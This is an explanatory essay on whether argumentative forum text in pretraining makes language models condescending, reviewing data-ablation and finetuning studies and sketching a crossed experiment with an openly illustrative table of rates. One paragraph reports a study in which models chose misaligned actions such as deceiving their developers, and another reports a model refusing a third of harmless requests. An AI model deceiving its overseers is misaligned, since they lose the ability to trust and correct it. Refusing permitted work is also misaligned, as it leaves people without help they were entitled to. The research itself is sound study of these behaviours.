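A direct test would train three copies of one open model on preference pairs. In the first copy's data, the user is always wrong and the better reply disagrees. The second copy's data includes as many users who are right as wrong, and the better reply agrees with those who are right. The third copy, a control like one in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, gets the same prompts as the second, but the better reply is chosen at random. Annotators would then code all three copies' replies to users who are right,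 including in casual conversations unlike anything in the training data. If only the first copy became argumentative, one-sided training would be enough to produce the habit, at least in that model. The next step would be to test whether the same training produces the habit in a model pretrained without the forums.

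## Retraining with and without a genre

An investigator can pretrain one model on text that includes forum arguments and another on text that doesn't, then finetune both in the same way. If the second model is reliably less condescending, the change in the pretraining text caused the difference. This is the most direct test of the claim about forums because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. Comparing registers, gradients or activations can suggest which genre to test, but doesn't change what the model learned from.

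The result of retraining without a genre depends on how the developer changes the training data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing documents, changing their weight and replacing one mixture of text with another are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't give the effect of another. A developer who deletes the forums must either train on less text or add other text, which may also affect the model's style.

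The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports using about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so training a model of that size on all of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours, and the comparison requires at least two models.

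### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues have done the most thorough retraining by register. They used English web text that Henriksson and colleagues' classifier had already labelled, and chose a less thoroughly cleaned version because cleaning might remove more of some registers than others. They trained 19 models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Each model took 10,752 GPU-hours to train.

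Twelve of the models were each trained on only one kind of text. Two more served as baselines, one trained on a random sample of the whole collection and the other on FineWeb, a widely used filtered web dataset. The table shows each model's average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FineWeb | 46.6% |
| Pages labelled as both instructions and informational description | 46.5% |
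| Random sample of all registers | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion, such as advertising | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

The low score for lyrics is unsurprising, since none of the benchmarks involves poetry. The ranking varied by task. The model trained on instructions beat almost all the others at reasoning about physical objects but was among the worst on general knowledge.

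The other five models used equal mixtures of several registers. A mixture of the instructional hybrids, instructions and descriptions scored 46.6%. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the best result in the study. Adding narrative lowered it to 47.2%, and adding interactive discussion lowered it further, to 46.4%. Adding spoken text then made almost no difference (46.5%).

The drop after adding discussion doesn't necessarily mean forum text did harm. The total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so each of the other five kinds of text fell from a fifth of the mixture to a sixth. Myntti and colleagues also trained only one model on each mixture, so they couldn't measure how much of a 0.9-point change was due to chance.

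More importantly, the experiment didn't measure tone. It tested base models on choosing among given answers, and a model could be extremely condescending in conversation and still score just as well on these benchmarks. An inexpensive first test would be to finetune the discussion-only model and the all-registers model on the same replies, then count each model's unwarranted corrections.

Opinion text, which includes opinion blogs, was successful as training data. Vetter and colleagues found many blogs and opinion posts among the pages that most activated their persona features, so a filter meant to remove arguments could also remove some of the most useful training text if it were broad enough to catch such pages.

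### Hostile text before and after finetuning

Other researchers have measured behaviour, although not condescension. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. Removing the "Social" group, 1.2% of the data, hardly changed how often the model produced toxic text (+0.4 on their scale). Removing books or general web pages had a much larger effect, reducing toxic text. A classifier rated the books as high-quality text, but they also stood out for profanity and sexual content, so the genre that seems most likely to cause a behaviour can be the wrong one. However, these were base models, and a toxicity score mainly detects insults, threats and obscenity.

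Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, came closer to the experiment needed here. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They trained two models for each mixture, then tried several ways of making them less toxic. The table gives average toxicity for one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

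| Stage | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After training on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Adding 4chan text to the pretraining data made the base model more toxic but the finetuned model less toxic. On a second set of prompts, the model trained with 4chan text had a toxicity score of 13.0 after preference training, compared with 29.7 for the model trained without it. The benefit stopped growing somewhere around 10% to 15% 4chan text. An investigator would have recommended removing 4chan after testing only the base models, but keeping it after testing only the finetuned ones.

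Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so finetuning can suppress it more precisely. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan text. If condescension works the same way, including forum arguments in the pretraining data might help a developer train it out. But a trait that is easy to suppress may also be easy to strengthen, and none of their finetuning recipes tested this by rewarding toxicity.

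Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal when they varied what the pretraining text said about AI. Their test described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers. Before finetuning, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding stories about misbehaving AI systems raised this to 51%, filtering out discussion of AI lowered it to 31%, and adding stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%. After identical finetuning, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. The model trained on stories of good behaviour kept its advantage, choosing the misaligned action 9% of the time against the ordinary model's 34% when both were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Because of the cost, the researchers did only one training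 run per mixture.

These reversals are hard to reconcile with studies cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), in which behaviours learned in pretraining were harder to remove by finetuning than the reverse. It is unknown which pattern would hold for condescension.

### When finetuning reveals a difference

Models from two pretraining mixtures can also seem identical until a later stage of finetuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model and trained each on a different source for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its training so far. They then finetuned all six on the same example replies and gave them the same preference training, running these two stages three times with different random seeds.

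After training on the example replies, the copy trained on ordinary web text and the copy trained on critiques of unsafe replies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training for general helpfulness then reduced the first copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the second's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also widened the gap, reducing the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points, even though both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

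The protection also largely disappeared when Lu and colleagues trained a model on the safety text first and filtered web text second. It shrank with less added text, too. In one comparison, the difference was 9.1 points when the added text equalled about 1% of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 at 0.01%. By the earlier rough estimate, the Linux kernel list makes up about 0.07% of Olmo 3's pretraining text, and it wasn't held back until the end. If training text affects tone the way it affects refusal, the list by itself should have little effect.

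In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied the finetuning as well as the pretraining. They gave about 10% of the pretraining documents short first-person comments in which a model assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of values. They then finetuned models pretrained with and without these comments on two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set matched the style and values of the comments, while the other kept the original answers.

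To separate the effects of the two stages, they calculated how much the matching replies improved the model with comments and subtracted how much the same replies improved the ordinary model. The difference was clearly positive on moral dilemmas unlike those in training, so the comments helped mainly when the finetuning matched them. The missing experiment on forums needs the same kind of subtraction.

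### The missing experiment

The design crosses two pretraining mixtures with two finetuning recipes. One mixture contains argumentative forum threads. The other replaces them with an equal number of tokens from civil threads on the same topics, in the same positions in the training order. Replacing them with encyclopaedia articles would be a mistake, because the second mixture would then also contain less conversation.

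Wettig and colleagues showed that developers can use topic and format labels together to select web text and adjust the proportions of topics and formats. Developers could use the labels to find forum threads about software, for example, but they would need another classifier and some human checking to separate argumentative threads from civil ones.

Both finetuning recipes use the same prompts, in which the user is right half the time. The neutral recipe rewards only accurate answers. The other also rewards correcting the user, even when the user is right, to crudely simulate badly designed training against sycophancy.

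The experiment pretrains three models on each mixture and finetunes each model separately with both recipes, for a total of six pretraining runs and 12 finetuned models. At the size Myntti and colleagues used, pretraining would take about 65,000 GPU-hours. The separate runs are essential, because thousands of replies from one pair of models can't show whether another pair would differ in the same way.

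Annotators would then code replies from every model without knowing which model wrote them. They should also code replies from the base models and from any checkpoints between finetuning stages, since a difference may reverse or appear late. Here are some made-up rates of condescension:

| | Neutral finetuning | Finetuning that rewards correction |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative forums | 6% | 30% |
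| Civil replacement | 3% | 12% |
| Difference | 3 points | 18 points |
| Odds ratio | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The forums add 3 percentage points under neutral finetuning and 18 under the other recipe. The *interaction*, the difference between these two effects, is 18 − 3 = 15 points. An investigator who tried only neutral finetuning would conclude that the forums have little effect.

Most of the 15-point interaction would appear even if the forum text had not changed how the model responds to the reward, so the interaction does not prove such a change. This is easier to see in odds, the probability of a condescending reply divided by the probability of any other reply. Under neutral finetuning, the odds are 0.06 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.064 with the forums and 0.03 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.031 without them, so the odds ratio is about 2.1.

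If finetuning only reweights replies by their reward, as in the formula from the previous section, it multiplies both models' odds by the same factor. In the model with the forums, the correction bonus raises the odds from 0.064 to 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43, a factor of about 6.7. The same factor would raise the other model's odds to about 0.21, a rate of 17%. Reweighting alone would therefore produce a gap between the models of 3 points without the bonus and 13 points with it, an interaction of about 10 points.

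The made-up rate is 12% rather than 17%, and the odds ratio rises to 3.1. Simple reweighting doesn't explain this difference. One possibility is that the forums gave the model a clearer representation of condescension, which the bonus could then strengthen more easily. A more mundane possibility is that the forum-trained model's condescending replies were better answers and so earned higher rewards. The investigator can check this by comparing the rewards. The investigator should also calculate the odds ratios separately for each kind of prompt, because pooling different kinds can change the ratio even when finetuning only reweights.

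Detecting this extra effect takes many replies. The second odds ratio is 1.5 times the first, but with 1,000 replies in each of the four cells, the 95% confidence interval for that 1.5 would run from about 0.9 to 2.5, which includes 1, or no extra effect. With 4,000 replies per cell, it would run from about 1.2 to 2.0. Both intervals ignore differences between training runs, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

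Other results would be just as informative. If both mixtures produced 30% under the correction bonus, the reward would be enough to create the habit without these threads. If the forum-trained model were less condescending after neutral finetuning, as with 4chan and toxicity, filtering out the forums could be counterproductive.

### What could go wrong

Removing programmers' forums from the pretraining data removes technical facts as well as a style of argument. A model trained without them may know less about obscure error messages and so miss mistakes it should correct, or "correct" users who are right. Either would change its apparent tone. The investigator should test both models' technical knowledge and compare their style on questions that both answer correctly. General benchmarks aren't enough, because none of the nine that Myntti and colleagues used tests programming.

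Removed text can also reach the model through other sources, since blogs quote forum threads, news sites report on them, and other sites copy them wholesale. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that removing academic sources raised accuracy on academic questions by 2.2 points, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9, probably because the web pages covered much of the same material. Finetuning can also reintroduce the influence of forums if the example replies come from a model that learned from them.

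Leakage makes the two models more alike and the forums seem less important. To check for it, the investigator could search the supposedly clean mixture for phrases peculiar to the removed threads, and test whether the base model trained on it can still use them correctly. If the kernel list were among the sources removed, a good test would be the "v2" that kernel reviewers ask for.

Results from small models may also be misleading. When Minder and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the inserted comments improved its choices on the moral dilemmas by about 2 points over an ordinary model. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the improvement was about 18 points. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that the age of the pretraining text affected a 1.5-billion-parameter model but had no clear effect on one with 20 million.

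A null result from a small model would therefore be weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT. Running the crossed design at two or three sizes would at least show whether the interaction grows with model size. Branching from a public checkpoint, as Lu and colleagues did, would make this affordable, but it would test only the effect of text added late in training.

### Removing, reweighting or rewriting

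If the forums did turn out to matter, a developer could remove the offending text, give it less weight or rewrite it.

Removing documents from the training data is the bluntest option. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the documents that made a small model toxic. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, heavy toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but also the model's ability to identify toxic text. If filtering out condescending text had a similar effect, an assistant would be less useful to someone trying to remove condescension from an email.

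Reweighting can be much more precise. When Coalson and colleagues penalised only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. Tokens chosen with a small model also worked for larger ones. Condescension may be harder to locate, since "you should read the whole paper" is only sometimes condescending. A simpler version would keep the same forums but sample their civil threads more often. Most emails on the kernel list are civil, even in threads with an argument, so there is plenty to sample.

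Rewriting a text keeps its information and changes its style, but the rewriting model may add its own habits or soften a necessary correction until it disappears. The finetuning that goes with a rewritten corpus also affects how the model behaves. SafeLM, a model whose developers rephrased unsafe web pages and added examples of refusal, refused 33.2% of harmless requests in tests by Minder and colleagues. When they finetuned its base model on their own replies instead, the rate fell to 17.3%. Minder and colleagues' method leaves the original text unchanged and adds a comment. For a forum quarrel, the comment could show how a good assistant would have made the same objection.

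Tice and colleagues' results support Cohen's point that removing bad conversations isn't enough without better ones to replace them. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. However, their examples were synthetic documents about AI systems making difficult decisions, and it is harder to say what a good argument about a Python loop looks like. Threads in which one person makes a correction, the other supplies evidence and the first concedes would be a promising place to start.

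The developer would also have to decide when to introduce the new text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues recommend intervening at the very start of pretraining, because that is when models form their representations of character traits. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only near the end failed to improve choices on the moral dilemmas. Tice and colleagues, however, found that adding good examples in only the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices compared with 13.2%). A developer could reasonably try adding the text late first, since that takes less compute, but a failure wouldn't show that adding it early would also fail.

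In the made-up table, replacing the forums reduces condescension from 30% to 12%, while dropping the correction bonus reduces it to 6% and requires no new pretraining. A developer who found that pattern should change the reward first. Replacing the forums as well would lower the rate to 3%, but only if the new conversations were better than the old ones. A toxicity filter would probably let through the pompous forums that Cohen warns against, because they contain few insults. People would have to read samples of the replacement text and code them for condescension before anybody trained a model on it.
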